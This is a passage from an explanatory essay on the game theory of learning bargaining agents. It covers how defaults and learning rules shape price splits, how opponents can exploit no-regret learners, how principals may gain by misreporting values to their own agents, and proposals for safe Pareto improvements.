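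In round 1 of the ultimatum game, the most common demand in Israel, Japan, Slovenia and the United States was half the money. By round 10, it was 60% in Israel and either 55% or 60% in Japan, but still half in Slovenia and the United States. When Roth and Erev started their learning rule from people's early choices, the typical Israeli simulation moved to 60% by about the fourth round, while the typical Slovenian one stayed at half for more than 1,000 rounds. So the same learning rule can turn modest differences in opening behaviour into lasting differences in how the money is divided.

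Their explanation is that a greedy proposer loses more from a refusal than the responder does, so proposers learn to moderate their demands before responders learn to give in. Responders then see few greedy demands to learn from.

Roth and Erev care more about this medium term than about where learning ends after infinitely many rounds. The three versions of the rule they ran behaved alike for thousands of rounds of the ultimatum game. By round 1,000,000, the version with experimentation and gradual forgetting had reached the subgame perfect demand in all five long runs, but the other two had not. Ten rounds of human data can't show which limit is right. They add that the environment usually changes before learning reaches its limit. None of the annual labour markets Roth had studied went more than 50 rounds without a change big enough to create a new game.

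This argument is somewhat weaker for software, because a company whose agents close 1,000 similar deals an hour would reach a million in six weeks. But reaching the long-run limit doesn't guarantee a sensible outcome. In one version, agents permanently dropped strategies they rarely used, and one simulated proposer settled on demanding 60% although the responder would very probably have accepted a demand for 80%. The proposer's principal would have lost a fifth of the surplus in every deal without seeing any refusals.

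### Rare mistakes and the Nash solution

In 1993, the economist H. Peyton Young proposed a model in which chance occasionally knocks a population from one settled split to another. Sellers and buyers play the Nash demand game. In each round:

1. Chance picks one seller and one buyer.
2. Each looks at a random sample of the other side's recent demands.
3. Each makes the best response to that sample or, with a small probability, a random demand.

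Without mistakes, play can settle into a *convention*, in which everyone expects the same split and claims accordingly. *The Evolution of Social Norms* (Young, 2015) describes such patterns as self-enforcing, because people want to conform when they expect everyone else to. Players abandon a convention only if enough mistakes turn up in the same sample.

Suppose claims move in steps of $1 and the seller normally gets *x* of the $40. If a fraction *p* of the buyers in her sample asked for $1 too much, she can keep claiming *x* and earn *x*(1 − *p*) on average, or claim *x* − 1 and be sure of getting it. She lowers her claim once *p* exceeds 1/*x*. By the same reasoning, the buyer lowers his once *p* exceeds 1/(40 − *x*). When the seller gets $30 and the buyer $10, she lowers her claim once mistakes exceed 3.3% of her sample. At an even split, neither side does so until mistakes exceed 5%.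 The even split is therefore the hardest to disrupt, and as mistakes become rarer the population spends nearly all its time there.

In general, Young's model selects the Nash bargaining solution. The side with more to lose from a clash gives way first, and how much a side loses depends partly on how it values its gains. If the buyer's satisfaction is the square root of his gain, the most durable price is $86.67, the same price Nash's formula gives.

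Better information about past deals also raises a side's share. If sellers' agents sample twice as many past deals as buyers' agents do, shifting them takes twice as many mistakes at any given share. The most durable split then gives the seller two-thirds of the surplus, which is also a price of $86.67. A buyer whose agent draws on only a handful of purchases may therefore be at a disadvantage against a seller with a complete sales log. The ability to anticipate the other side matters less. *Clever Agents in Young's Evolutionary Bargaining Model* considers agents that predict the other side's best response and respond to that. These agents sometimes gain, but if everyone is equally well informed about past play, learning still selects the Nash solution.

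The selected split can also depend on what mistakes look like. Hwang, Lim and colleagues, in *Conventional contracts, intentional behavior and logit choice*, compare four kinds of mistake in a stricter game, where both sides must name exactly the same division to get anything. For the plain bicycle, all four lead to $80. For the buyer with square-root satisfaction, their formulas give four different prices:

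| | All mistakes equally likely | Costly mistakes rarer |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes in either direction | $84.72 (Kalai–Smorodinsky) | $82.46 (a new "logit" solution) |
| Only demands that are too high | $86.67 (Nash) | $65.84 (egalitarian) |

The egalitarian solution equalises the two sides' satisfaction, so it depends on the units used to measure satisfaction. If the buyer's agent recorded the same tastes with numbers 6.3 times as large, the price would be $84.72 instead of $65.84, and few buyers would think to ask what scale their agent used.

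Hwang and colleagues also ran experiments with people, in which mistakes with larger losses were rarer and 83% of mistakes could be read as attempts to get more. They therefore consider the egalitarian solution the most likely of the four. The Nash demand game is less sensitive to the error rule. *Positive feedback in coordination games* (Hwang and Rey-Bellet, 2017) shows that it still leads to the Nash solution when mistakes with larger losses are rarer. If mistakes are also always attempts to get more, the split is more equal.

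These results all apply over a period long enough for whole populations to jump between conventions. Gale and colleagues call this the "ultralong run" and doubt that it matters for laboratory data.

### Identical learners and unequal shares

In Young's model, two sides with the same tastes and information end up with equal shares. Kamp and Fish (2024), in *Equal Merit Does Not Imply Equality*, show that this need not happen when two identical bargainers learn from each other. They study firms and job candidates, but their simplest case is the ultimatum game again. The proposer's agent chooses an offer while the responder's agent chooses the lowest offer it will accept, its *threshold*. Both use a version of *follow the regularised leader*:

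1. Start with a preset offer or threshold.
2. After each round, calculate what every possible choice would have earned against the other side's actual choice, and add this to a running total.
3. Play the choice with the highest total, after subtracting a small penalty from every choice except a preset reference point. If several choices tie, take the highest.

Kamp and Fish prove that if the penalty is small enough, the agents settle on a Nash equilibrium. The responder's share equals the lowest of the proposer's first offer, the responder's first threshold and the responder's reference point.

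Suppose the seller's agent first offers $20, and the buyer's agent has both its threshold and its reference point at $12. The first buyer gets $20. The seller's agent then calculates that an offer of $12 would have earned $28 instead of $20, so it offers $12 from then on. The buyer's agent calculates that any threshold up to $20 would have done equally well, so it stays at $12. Every later buyer pays $88. If both had been set at $20, every buyer would have paid $80. Setting them at $25 would not have helped further, because the seller's first offer would then have been the lowest of the three numbers.

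With a second round of bargaining, the gap can be very large. In one example, a firm opens by offering half to each of two equally productive candidates. One candidate's algorithm initially accepts very little, while the other's initially demands nearly everything. If shares move in steps of 5%, the first candidate ends up with 5% of the surplus and the second with 95%. In simulations with a range of starting points, the algorithm always reached an equilibrium within 300 rounds, typically an unequal one.

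Kamp and Fish show that the algorithm has no regret under one type of penalty and that it converges under another, so they haven't shown that a no-regret agent would end up in these equilibria. The algorithm must also be given the other side's threshold after every round, which a real seller's agent rarely learns.

Unequal shares can arise even without naive learners. Kamp and Fish also model a market where firms and candidates make alternating offers and can walk away to find another partner. Suppose they lose 10% of the surplus with each round of delay and 40% by walking away. Two equally large groups of identical candidates can then get about 8% and 71% of the surplus in a subgame perfect equilibrium, because everyone shares the same expectations about what each group will accept. Shares that were equalised once might become unequal again if those expectations stayed the same.

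### What the principal inherits

A buyer with a $90 limit might pay $88 for a bicycle because his agent started with a threshold of $12, a default chosen by someone at a software company. His neighbour, whose agent started at $20, might pay $80 for the same bicycle. The first buyer's deal is acceptable, authorised and efficient, but it is much more doubtful that he would approve of it if he knew that the default fully explained the price.

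Gale and colleagues cite a laboratory experiment that randomly steered groups of people towards different equilibria of the Nash demand game. Afterwards, the claim each group had settled on was a very good predictor of the claim its members called fair. This makes it less reassuring that people who haggle for themselves also seem content with customs they never chose. Asking the buyer whether $88 seems fair, after his agent has reported a year of similar prices, may likewise reveal only what he has become used to.

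Competition can make starting points irrelevant. In Roth and Erev's market game, the price rose to the top within ten rounds in all four countries, wherever the bidding began. The buyers were left with almost nothing. But a buyer can check that eight other people wanted the item, and he will probably find a high price easier to accept for that reason than because of a default setting.

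## Theory of exploiting a learning agent

A poorly chosen default can cost a buyer $8 without anybody intending it. An opponent who knows that the buyer's agent learns can deliberately take more, using only a well-chosen sequence of offers, without persuasion or trick messages.

Suppose the two sides repeatedly play the $40 game with demands of $10, $20 and $30. The seller's agent demands $30 every time, and the buyer's agent uses multiplicative weights with a learning rate of 0.69, as in the earlier example. Only a demand of $10 earns the buyer anything, so its weight grows by 26% a round while the other two stay the same. The buyer's agent demands $10 with probability 1/3 in the first round, 89% after 12 rounds and 99.8% after 30. On average, about five negotiations fail over those 30 rounds. After 15 rounds, the seller's expected total earnings are higher than they would have been with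 an even split.

An agent using any other no-regret rule also gives in. Each time the buyer's agent demands more than $10, it earns $10 less than a fixed demand of $10 would have. With a learning rate tuned to 1,000 rounds, its total expected regret is at most about $700, so on average it can demand more than $10 in at most about 70 of those rounds.

The buyer ends up paying $90 for the bicycle. His agent has no regret, and each deal is acceptable and efficient, but the buyer gets a quarter of the surplus.

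With demands in steps of $1, the seller's agent could hold out for $39. The buyer's agent would take much longer to learn to accept, because it loses only $1 by refusing. By the same standard bound, it might refuse in up to 53% of the first 10,000 rounds. Slow learning about small losses also sustained fair offers in Gale and colleagues' model, but here it only delays the bad outcome.

### The Stackelberg value

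A player's *Stackelberg value* is the most they can earn by committing first to a strategy, when the other player best-responds to it. The strategy may choose actions at random, with fixed probabilities. In our game, each side's Stackelberg value is $30.

*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) proves that an "optimiser" can get an average payoff as close as it likes to its Stackelberg value against any no-regret learner, provided that none of the learner's actions is always matched or beaten by a mixture of its other actions. The proof generalises the argument about the 70 rounds. The optimiser adjusts its strategy slightly so that the response it wants is strictly the learner's best, and every other response then adds to the learner's regret.

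They also found that the optimiser can't do better than this if the two payoffs always add up to the same total, or if the learner has only two actions. It sometimes can if the learner has three actions and uses a *mean-based* algorithm. Such algorithms, which include multiplicative weights, rarely pick an action whose total past payoff is clearly below that of the best action.

Their example is a small abstract game. Each cell below gives the optimiser's payoff, then the learner's. The value 0.1 replaces a smaller number in the original.

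| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The optimiser wants the learner to play Right while it plays Bottom. But if the optimiser commits to Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best response is Middle, which makes the optimiser lose 2. The optimiser's Stackelberg value is 0.

Suppose they play 1,000 rounds and the optimiser plays Top in the first 500. The learner settles on Left, which builds up a lead of 50 points over Right and 550 over Middle. The optimiser then switches to Bottom. After 50 more rounds, Left has lost its lead over Right and the learner moves to Right. Middle is now the best response, but it is still 450 points behind because of the first 500 rounds. The learner therefore plays Right for the remaining 450 rounds, and the optimiser earns 2 points in each. The optimiser averages 0.9 points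 per round, compared with the game's Stackelberg value of 0.

The learner earns nothing overall, but it has no regret, since always playing Middle or always playing Right would also have earned nothing.

### Swap regret

The learner's mistake shows up if we look only at the rounds in which it played Right. Playing Middle in those rounds would have earned it 450 points more. *Swap regret* measures this kind of loss. It extends the stricter notion of regret from Hart and Mas-Colell's work by allowing several replacements at once. If φ is any rule that assigns a replacement to each action, average swap regret is

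max over φ of (1/*T*) Σ [*u*(φ(*d*_t), *e*_t) − *u*(*d*_t, *e*_t)].

A *no-swap-regret* rule shrinks average swap regret to zero or below. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) explains why such a rule would resist the trick. The rule keeps a separate record of the rounds in which it played each action, so when it switches to Right, it starts collecting fresh evidence, and Middle soon looks better.

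Deng and colleagues prove that no optimiser can average more than its Stackelberg value against a no-swap-regret learner in the long run. This is because the optimiser's moves, over all the rounds in which the learner played one particular action, amount to a mixed strategy. The learner's action must be close to a best response to that strategy, since otherwise the learner would have done better by swapping it for another. So the optimiser can't have averaged much more than its Stackelberg value in those rounds. The same is true for each of the learner's other actions.

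But in the $40 game the Stackelberg value is $30. If the other side always demands $30, the best response is to demand $10, so an agent that does so has no swap regret either. The buyer therefore still gets $10 under the stronger rule.

The cap can also take a very long time to bind. In one of Hartline's examples, the learner would lose only a tiny amount by choosing the action the leader prefers. If that amount is one cent, the leader can earn 50 cents a round while the learner's average regret is half a cent, even though the leader's Stackelberg value is zero.

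### Free goods followed by high prices

The same weakness can be very expensive for a buyer. *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) studies a seller who offers one item per round to a buyer whose value for it changes at random. In the paper's example, scaled up to dollars, the item is worth $25 to the buyer with probability 1/2, $50 with probability 1/4 and $100 with probability 1/4. The best fixed price earns the seller an average of $25 per round.

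Suppose instead that there are 1,200 rounds, and that the buyer's agent can bid either nothing or $100. In the first 600 rounds, a bid of $100 wins the item for free. In the last 600, it wins the item at a price of $100. The agent is mean-based and keeps a separate record for each of the three values:

- When the item is worth $100, the agent never loses by bidding, so it bids throughout.
- When it is worth $50, the agent gains $50 per purchase in the first half and loses $50 per purchase in the second. Its total only falls to zero in the last round, so it also bids throughout.
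- When it is worth $25, the agent gains $25 per purchase and then loses $75, so it stops around round 800.

The seller collects $100 in each of rounds 601 to 800 and in about half of the last 400 rounds, for a total of $40,000, or $33.33 per round. By adding more possible bids and timing the free periods carefully, she can get arbitrarily close to $50 per round, which is the item's full value to the buyer. She doesn't need to know how likely each value is, because the same scheme works whatever the probabilities are.

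This is worse for the buyer than the $90 bicycle. He may break even on average, but many purchases are unacceptable because he pays $100 for something worth $25 or $50 to him. The mathematics is the same if each value belongs to a different customer of the same service, as long as each customer's agent learns separately.

Forbidding the agent to bid more than the item is worth helps, but the seller can still earn more than she would with the fixed price. She can start with a minimum bid of $50 and lower it to $25 after a third of the rounds. When the item is worth $100, the agent keeps bidding $50 to the end, because bidding $25 never makes up for the early rounds, when that bid would have won nothing. The seller averages $29.17, the most she can get in this example from a no-regret buyer who never overbids.

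Braverman and colleagues also give a learning rule that removes the seller's advantage. The agent must have no regret relative to any fixed bid, or relative to behaving as it does when the item is worth less. In the first scheme, the agent stops buying at round 800 when the item is worth $25. If it had also stopped at round 800 when the item was worth $50, it would have kept two-thirds of its gains from the free rounds. An agent that makes this comparison learns to stop, and the seller can then do no better in the long run than charge the best fixed price.

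### Cutting the same cake every day

An opponent can also exploit what an agent's choices reveal. *Dueling Over Dessert, Mastering the Art of Repeated Cake Cutting* (Brânzei, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2024) studies two players who divide a new, identical cake each day. Alice cuts the cake in two, and Bob sees the cut before choosing a piece.

Suppose Alice values every part of the cake equally, while Bob values the rightmost 30% as much as the rest. If Bob always takes the piece he prefers, Alice can search for the cut that leaves him indifferent. She cuts at 50% and he takes the right piece, so the point must lie further right. She cuts at 75% and he takes the left piece, so she tries 62.5%, and so on. After ten cuts she knows the point to within 0.1% of the cake. From then on she cuts just short of 70%. Bob takes the right piece, which he values at slightly more than half, and she keeps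 nearly 70% of the cake.

If Bob values the cake evenly within each of the two parts, a cut at 58.3% would have given each of them 58.3% of the cake by their own valuation. Bob's honest choices therefore left him about eight percentage points worse off than that equal division would have.

Brânzei and colleagues show that Alice can do nearly as well if Bob only usually picks his favourite piece, as long as his total regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds. She repeats each cut many times and goes by his majority choice. Bob has the best chance of misleading her when she cuts close to his indifference point, because a false choice there hurts him little but hurts her a lot.

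Bob can also keep Alice's long-run average to no more than half while averaging at least half himself. He divides the cake into many thin slices that he values equally and, for each slice, alternates between taking the left and right pieces each time her cut falls in it. But Bob also got about half when Alice was exploiting him. In this example the defence lowers her average by 20 percentage points and barely raises his, so it's not clear that a principal should want it, except perhaps as a threat to obtain the 58.3% division.

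They also prove that both players average one half if both use fictitious play and Bob chooses before he sees the cut. However, the split on individual days is far from even. If Bob has chosen right more often than left, Alice expects to receive the left piece, so she cuts at the far right end to make that piece the whole cake. Bob gets nothing until left looks better based on Alice's past cuts, then he switches and takes whole cakes himself. Once he has chosen left more often than right, Alice moves her cut to the other end.

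Alice makes a real division only when Bob's past choices are exactly balanced. On nearly all other days one player gets everything, and the lucky and unlucky runs cancel out. The averages also settle slowly. After 1,000 days, the theorem guarantees only that Bob's average is within 10 percentage points of half and Alice's is within 20.

### What the defences cost

No-swap-regret rules have the strongest theoretical support. *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2024) proves that no other algorithm does at least as well as these rules against every opponent and clearly better against some. The same is not true of multiplicative weights in some games. The paper also proves that all no-swap-regret rules give an opponent the same long-run options, so it matters little which one a principal picks. *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents*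 (2024) studies which learning algorithm is best for a principal to commit to, given a probability estimate of what the opponent wants.

The protection has drawbacks, though. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues cite work on contracts in which both sides earn more if the learner can be manipulated. An opponent may also find it easier to work out how to play against a no-swap-regret agent. In *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?*, Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli (2023) describe games in which an opponent who doesn't know the learner's payoffs can find its best commitment fairly quickly against any no-swap-regret learner, but needs exponentially many rounds against a mean-based one.

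Hartline notes that games with private information require stronger conditions than no swap regret. Bargaining with unknown reservation values is such a game.

Protecting several learners at once is even harder. In *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games*, Collina, Fullerton and colleagues (2026) consider sellers whose pricing algorithms interact with the owner of a marketplace. Even if every seller uses a no-swap-regret rule, the owner may profit by changing its behaviour over time. The researchers construct algorithms that jointly prevent this, but the sellers must know one another's payoffs and compute a Nash equilibrium in every round. They also prove that no efficient algorithms can prevent it in every game unless Nash equilibria are easy to compute.

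*The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) shows that finding a nearly optimal way to exploit a mean-based learner is NP-hard in general, so probably no fast method works for every game. This gives the bicycle buyer little protection, because always demanding $30 takes no computation.

Noisy information doesn't reliably protect the learner either. *Noise Shapes the Surplus* (2026), also by Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, shows that in zero-sum games an opponent can often still earn more than the value of the game. However, the extra gain per round shrinks to zero, and under standard learning rates, playing 100 times as many rounds increases the total extra gain only about tenfold.

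None of these defences prevents the 30–10 split, since Deng and colleagues' guarantee to the optimiser covers *every* no-regret learner. To do better, the buyer's agent has to accept regret. For example, it could demand $20 every time, and a learning opponent would then come down to $20. If the opponent insisted on $30, neither side would get anything, and the buyer would give up $10 in every round. He would need to approve of those lost deals in advance.

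### When both sides commit

Learning is not a stable choice for the principals even if their two learners settle on 20–20, because either principal could switch to an agent that always demands $30 and earn close to $30 per round. For neither to gain by switching, both would already have to be earning about $30, but there is only $40 to share. Brown and colleagues show that in almost any game without a pure Nash equilibrium, at least one of two no-swap-regret learners would do significantly better by committing to its Stackelberg strategy. The $40 game has the same problem even though it has pure equilibria.

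If both principals switch, both agents demand $30 forever and never trade. Suppose each principal must choose between a committed agent and a learner, and two learners would split the surplus evenly. In one equilibrium, each principal commits with probability 1/2. A quarter of the pairs then never reach a deal, and each principal averages $15, compared with the $20 each would get if both chose learners.

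Letting players commit to demands at little loss to themselves can make outcomes much worse. *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining* (Pei, 2025) models two players who can each stay flexible or give up some payoff to commit to a demand of at least half the surplus. Incompatible commitments destroy the surplus. If only one player commits, the other accepts what is left, and if both stay flexible, they follow the existing custom. In a single negotiation, any player who commits demands the whole surplus.

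Suppose the custom is an even split of the $40 and committing costs $2. If the other side commits with probability *p*, staying flexible earns 20(1 − *p*) on average and committing earns 40(1 − *p*) − 2. These are equal when *p* is 90%. In this equilibrium, 81% of negotiations end in conflict, and each side expects to gain $2. If committing costs only 20 cents, conflict rises to 98% and the expected gain falls to 20 cents. This is worrying for software, because fixing a demand in code costs almost nothing. In other equilibria, only one side commits, and it takes everything.

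Pei finds a more hopeful possibility when each agreement becomes the custom for the next negotiation. If the players are patient and lose little by committing, there are equilibria in which both commit to demanding half in almost every round. Giving in now would set a bad precedent, so each side has a reason to insist on its half.

A no-regret learner ignores such effects, but its principal can take them into account. Kolumbus and Nisan show that she can get much the same effect as commitment without changing agents, by giving her own learner false information.

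## Theory of principals misinstructing their own agents

A learning agent that receives false figures for its principal's costs or values will learn whatever behaviour suits those figures. Kolumbus and Nisan call the game between principals who each decide what to tell their own agents the *meta-game*. It works as follows:

1. Each principal *i* has true parameters *s*_i, such as her reservation value. She reports parameters *p*_i to her agent, truthfully or not.
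2. The agents play the underlying game for *T* rounds. Each one learns as if the parameters it received were true.
3. Each principal's payoff is her average true gain, (1/*T*) Σ *u*_i(*s*_i, *a*_t), where *a*_t lists what all the agents did in round *t*.

The meta-game is *manipulation-free* if truthful reporting by all principals is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no principal gains by misleading her own agent when the others report truthfully.

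By misleading her own agent, a principal can change what the other side learns to do. Telling her agent the truth is therefore not necessarily best, even though a no-regret agent does well against the moves the other side actually makes.

### Firms that understate their costs

Suppose two firms sell the same product at a price of 1 minus the total quantity they produce. Each has a true cost of 1/2 per unit and lets an agent set its quantity. In markets of this kind, the average play of any no-regret agents converges to the Nash equilibrium for the costs the firms *report*. If the reports are *x*_1 and *x*_2, firm 1's agent produces (1 + *x*_2 − 2*x*_1)/3 on average, as long as both firms stay in the market. The table shows the results, with profits calculated from the true costs.

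| Reported costs | Quantities | Price | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/6 and 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/36 | 1/36 |
| 3/8 and 1/2 | 1/4 and 1/8 | 5/8 | 1/32 | 1/64 |
| 2/5 and 2/5 | 1/5 and 1/5 | 3/5 | 1/50 | 1/50 |

If firm 2 is truthful, firm 1 does best by reporting a cost of 3/8. Its agent then produces too much for the firm's real costs, which would lower its profit if nothing else changed. But firm 2's agent learns to cut production from 1/6 to 1/8, and this more than makes up for the loss. Firm 1 earns exactly its Stackelberg value, the profit it would get by committing to a quantity in advance.

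Firm 2 has the same temptation. In equilibrium both report 2/5, and each earns 28% less than if both had told the truth. The firms' customers benefit from the lower price.

Manipulation by misreporting to one's own agent is common in two-firm markets with linear demand and costs. Kolumbus and Nisan prove that such a market is manipulation-free only if one firm would produce nothing under truthful reports, or if both firms have zero costs. A firm with much lower costs than its rival can sometimes understate them so much that the rival's agent stops producing. The low-cost firm then earns at least as much as it would with truthful reports.

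### Misreports that help both sides

In another of their examples, both principals benefit. One chooses between Top and Bottom, and the other between Left and Right. The first principal earns 1 from Top and 2 from Bottom if the other side plays Left, and 3 from Top and 4 from Bottom if it plays Right. If she instructs her agent truthfully, it learns to play Bottom, the other agent responds with Left, and she earns 2.

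The first principal wants the other agent to play Right, which it does only if her agent plays Top often enough. So she tells her agent that Top against Left is worth 5, when it is really worth 1. On average, her agent now plays Top half the time and the other agent plays Right three-quarters of the time, which gives her a true average payoff of 3. If the second principal then misreports as profitably as possible, play approaches Top and Right. The first principal gets 3 and the second gets 4, and both do better than if they had reported honestly.

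In variants of matching pennies, either principal can gain by misreporting alone, but when both misreport in equilibrium, their payoffs are the same as if both had told the truth. Depending on the game, misreporting can hurt both sides, help both, or make no difference.

### Auctions

In *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (2021), Kolumbus and Nisan find that bidders who use learning agents often gain by misreporting their values to those agents in second-price auctions, where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. In first-price auctions, where the winner pays her own bid, they should report truthfully. This reverses the textbook advice for people who bid directly, which is to bid their true value in a second-price auction and less in a first-price one.

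Suppose a bidder values an item at $40, her rival values it at $50, and both have agents that use multiplicative weights in a long series of second-price auctions. If she truthfully reports $40 to her agent, she loses essentially every auction. If she reports $100, her agent learns to bid above $50 and wins nearly every time, even though her rival values the item more. In the simulation, scaled to these values, her agent pays about $27 on average, so she gains about $13 per auction. Her rival's agent loses whatever it bids, so it doesn't learn to bid all the way up to $50.

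In a first-price auction, the winning agent keeps trying lower bids until the other agent starts to win. If both agents are mean-based and their bids converge, the bidder with the higher value wins and pays roughly the second-highest value. This is the outcome of a second-price auction, so a principal does best by reporting its true value to its agent. Kolumbus and Nisan suspect that the result holds for multiplicative weights without assuming convergence. They also show that some other no-regret algorithms can settle on much lower prices.

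Bidders may also gain at the auctioneer's expense. In a simplified first-price auction for two advertising slots, the meta-game between two bidders with equal values has an equilibrium in which one exaggerates as much as possible and the other understates somewhat. The bidders then keep 89% of the total value and the auctioneer gets 11%, compared with 31% if both bidders report truthfully. *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (2024) considers payments to a rival's agent as another way to influence it, and proves that a second-price auction for one item is not stable when the two highest values differ.

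### Hidden reservation values

The bicycle's buyer and seller can also mislead their agents. Suppose the agents split the *reported* surplus equally. If the buyer honestly reports $100 and the seller honestly reports $60, the price is $80. If the buyer reports $70 instead, he pays $65.

If both principals know both true values, they are essentially playing the Nash demand game again, this time through their instructions. Any price from $60 to $100 can be an equilibrium, and so can failing to reach a deal.

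Buyers and sellers seldom know each other's reservation values. Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson modeled this case in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (1983). Both sides submit sealed offers, and each side's equilibrium offer depends on its own reservation value and its beliefs about the other's.

Suppose each true value is equally likely to lie anywhere from $0 to $100, independently of the other, and each principal knows only their own. If the reports overlap, the agents trade halfway between them. In one equilibrium, both reports are linear functions of the true values:

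- A buyer with value *v* reports (2/3)*v* + $8.33.
- A seller with reservation value *c* reports (2/3)*c* + $25.

The buyer's rule balances paying more against trading more often, given that the seller's reports are spread evenly from $25 to $91.67. If the buyer raises his report *b* by a dollar, he pays 50 cents more whenever the seller's report is between $25 and *b*. He also gains some trades with sellers who report about *b*, each worth *v* − *b* to him. He should stop raising his report when *v* − *b* = (*b* − 25)/2, which gives the formula above. The seller's rule follows similarly.

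Our buyer and seller would report $75 and $65 and trade at $70. But if the buyer valued the bicycle at $80, he would report $61.67. The agents would then find no overlap and miss a $20 surplus.

In this equilibrium, agents trade only when the true surplus is at least $25. They therefore miss 44% of the worthwhile trades, but these are the least valuable ones. The average combined gain per meeting falls from $16.67 with honest reports to $14.06, so the agents capture about 84% of the available gains.

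As with the two firms, each principal has a private reason to cause a shared loss:

| Who misreports | Buyer's average gain | Seller's average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | $8.33 | $8.33 |
| Only the buyer, as profitably as possible | $11.11 | $3.70 |
| Both, in the linear equilibrium | $7.03 | $7.03 |

In 1983, the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that, in general, no trading rule can remove this loss. Suppose the two values are private and independent, and it is uncertain whether a trade would be worthwhile. If both parties must be willing to take part and nobody outside subsidises them, no rule can ensure that every worthwhile trade happens in equilibrium. For the values in our example, no rule can achieve more than 27/32 of the possible gains from trade.

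A subsidy can solve the problem. If the buyer pays $60, the seller receives $100 and a third party covers the $40 difference, neither principal's report changes the price they themselves pay or receive, so neither has a reason to lie. But few marketplaces would pay the whole surplus on every sale.

The theorem also covers more sophisticated agents, because they still turn two principals' instructions into a trade or no trade, and the principals can choose those instructions strategically. It would not apply if agents could verify their principals' true values, or if principals were honest even when it cost them money. Whether principals are that honest is a question for experiments with people.

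### Strategic delegation before software

The idea that a principal can gain by distorting an agent's aims is much older than learning algorithms. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in the 1950s that a negotiator with less authority can have more bargaining power. A seller has little reason to hold out for $80 if she knows that the buyer's agent cannot pay more than $70.

In the 1980s, John Vickers and then Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd applied this reasoning to companies. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (Xie, 2026) describes Fershtman and Judd's 1987 paper as a study of owners who publicly distort their managers' incentives to change what rival managers do. In the market above, for example, an owner could base a manager's pay 80% on profit and 20% on sales revenue. The manager would then maximize revenue minus 80% of costs, behaving as if the unit cost were 2/5 instead of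 1/2. If both owners do this, each firm produces 1/5 and earns 1/50, as in Kolumbus and Nisan's equilibrium.

In the older models, the rival normally has to see the contract and believe that the owner won't secretly change it. Learning agents don't need to see the false report, because they respond to the behaviour it causes. So a principal can get the benefit of commitment while keeping her instructions secret, provided the agents meet often enough to learn. In a single sale, the seller's agent would still need a reason to believe that the buyer's ceiling is real.

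### Safe Pareto improvements

One response is to accept that principals will disagree about how to divide the gains, and to try only to make failed negotiations less harmful. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer define a *safe Pareto improvement* as a change to the agents' instructions that leaves every principal at least as well off as before, whatever the agents would have done under the original instructions. So the principals don't have to estimate how likely a failure is.

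In their main example, two countries each appoint a commission to decide whether to demand an oil-rich desert and whether to send an army. Having an army is always better than not having one, so both commissions raise armies, and if both demand the desert there is a war. The countries could instead tell their commissions not to raise armies and to treat a clash of peaceful demands as if it were as bad as war. The commissions would then face the same strategic problem as before and should make the same demands, but a clash would do no harm.

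The bicycle's buyer and seller could do something similar. Suppose they agree that the sale will go ahead at $80 if their agents' demands add up to more than $40, but that the agents must bargain as if such a clash still meant no deal. If the agents would have settled on $30 for the seller and $10 for the buyer, the outcome is the same. If both would have demanded $30, each principal now gets $20 instead of nothing.

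The agents must keep treating a clash as a failure. Otherwise they would lose nothing by demanding $30, so both would demand it every time and every sale would happen at $80. A seller who expected her agent to win $30 would refuse to agree to that arrangement.

The argument requires each principal to give binding instructions that the other side can read, so that neither can secretly withdraw. It also requires the agents to avoid actions that are always worse than some alternative, and to play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the actions and the scale of the payoffs. A conventional program may well satisfy the last condition, but an agent that responds to the wording of its instructions might not.

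The larger difficulty is that principals may change their instructions once failure would do them less harm. A seller who would have told her agent to demand $20 might choose $30 if she gets $20 even when the agents' demands clash. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation that studies conflict between AI systems, thinks others might refuse a safe Pareto improvement for this reason. One answer is to participate only if the other side's demands are the same as they would have been if you had refused. Another is to require the demands it would have made if it had known from the start that you would refuse. The other side can meet the first condition but not the second. For example, it might demand 60% whether or not you participate because it expected you to, but would otherwise have demanded 50%.

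DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé describe a version based on renegotiation in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024). The programs first work out the default outcome. If it is inefficient and both programs support renegotiation, they replace it with one that is better for both. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, the paper gives conditions under which parties would choose to participate and would end up no worse off than if they had conceded completely. If two agents both demand $30, each principal would then get at least $10.

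Those conditions are demanding. The principals must choose their programs simultaneously and be able to check how the other program would have behaved in situations that never arise. Each must also expect that its own willingness to renegotiate won't make the other side bargain harder. The Center on Long-Term Risk is trying to find out which of these assumptions are necessary.

The principals also have to agree on an improvement. If they choose $85 instead of $80 as the price after a clash, the seller gains at the buyer's expense, so they may bargain over the improvement too. Oesterheld and Conitzer acknowledge this problem, but point out that a principal can benefit without solving it. The buyer could accept any efficient improvement the seller proposes, because any price below $100 is better for him than no deal, but a seller who knows he will accept can propose $99.

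Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, show that improvements exist in more situations if the principals can make payments, to each other or to an outsider. Suppose each agent demands $10 a third of the time and $30 otherwise, so each principal averages $10. Their proposal would work roughly as follows:

1. The principals agree to trade the bicycle whatever happens, with payments that leave each of them with exactly what the agents' demands would have earned.
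2. If both agents demand $30, both principals therefore end up with nothing, although the trade has created a $40 gain. If both demand $10, $20 is left over.
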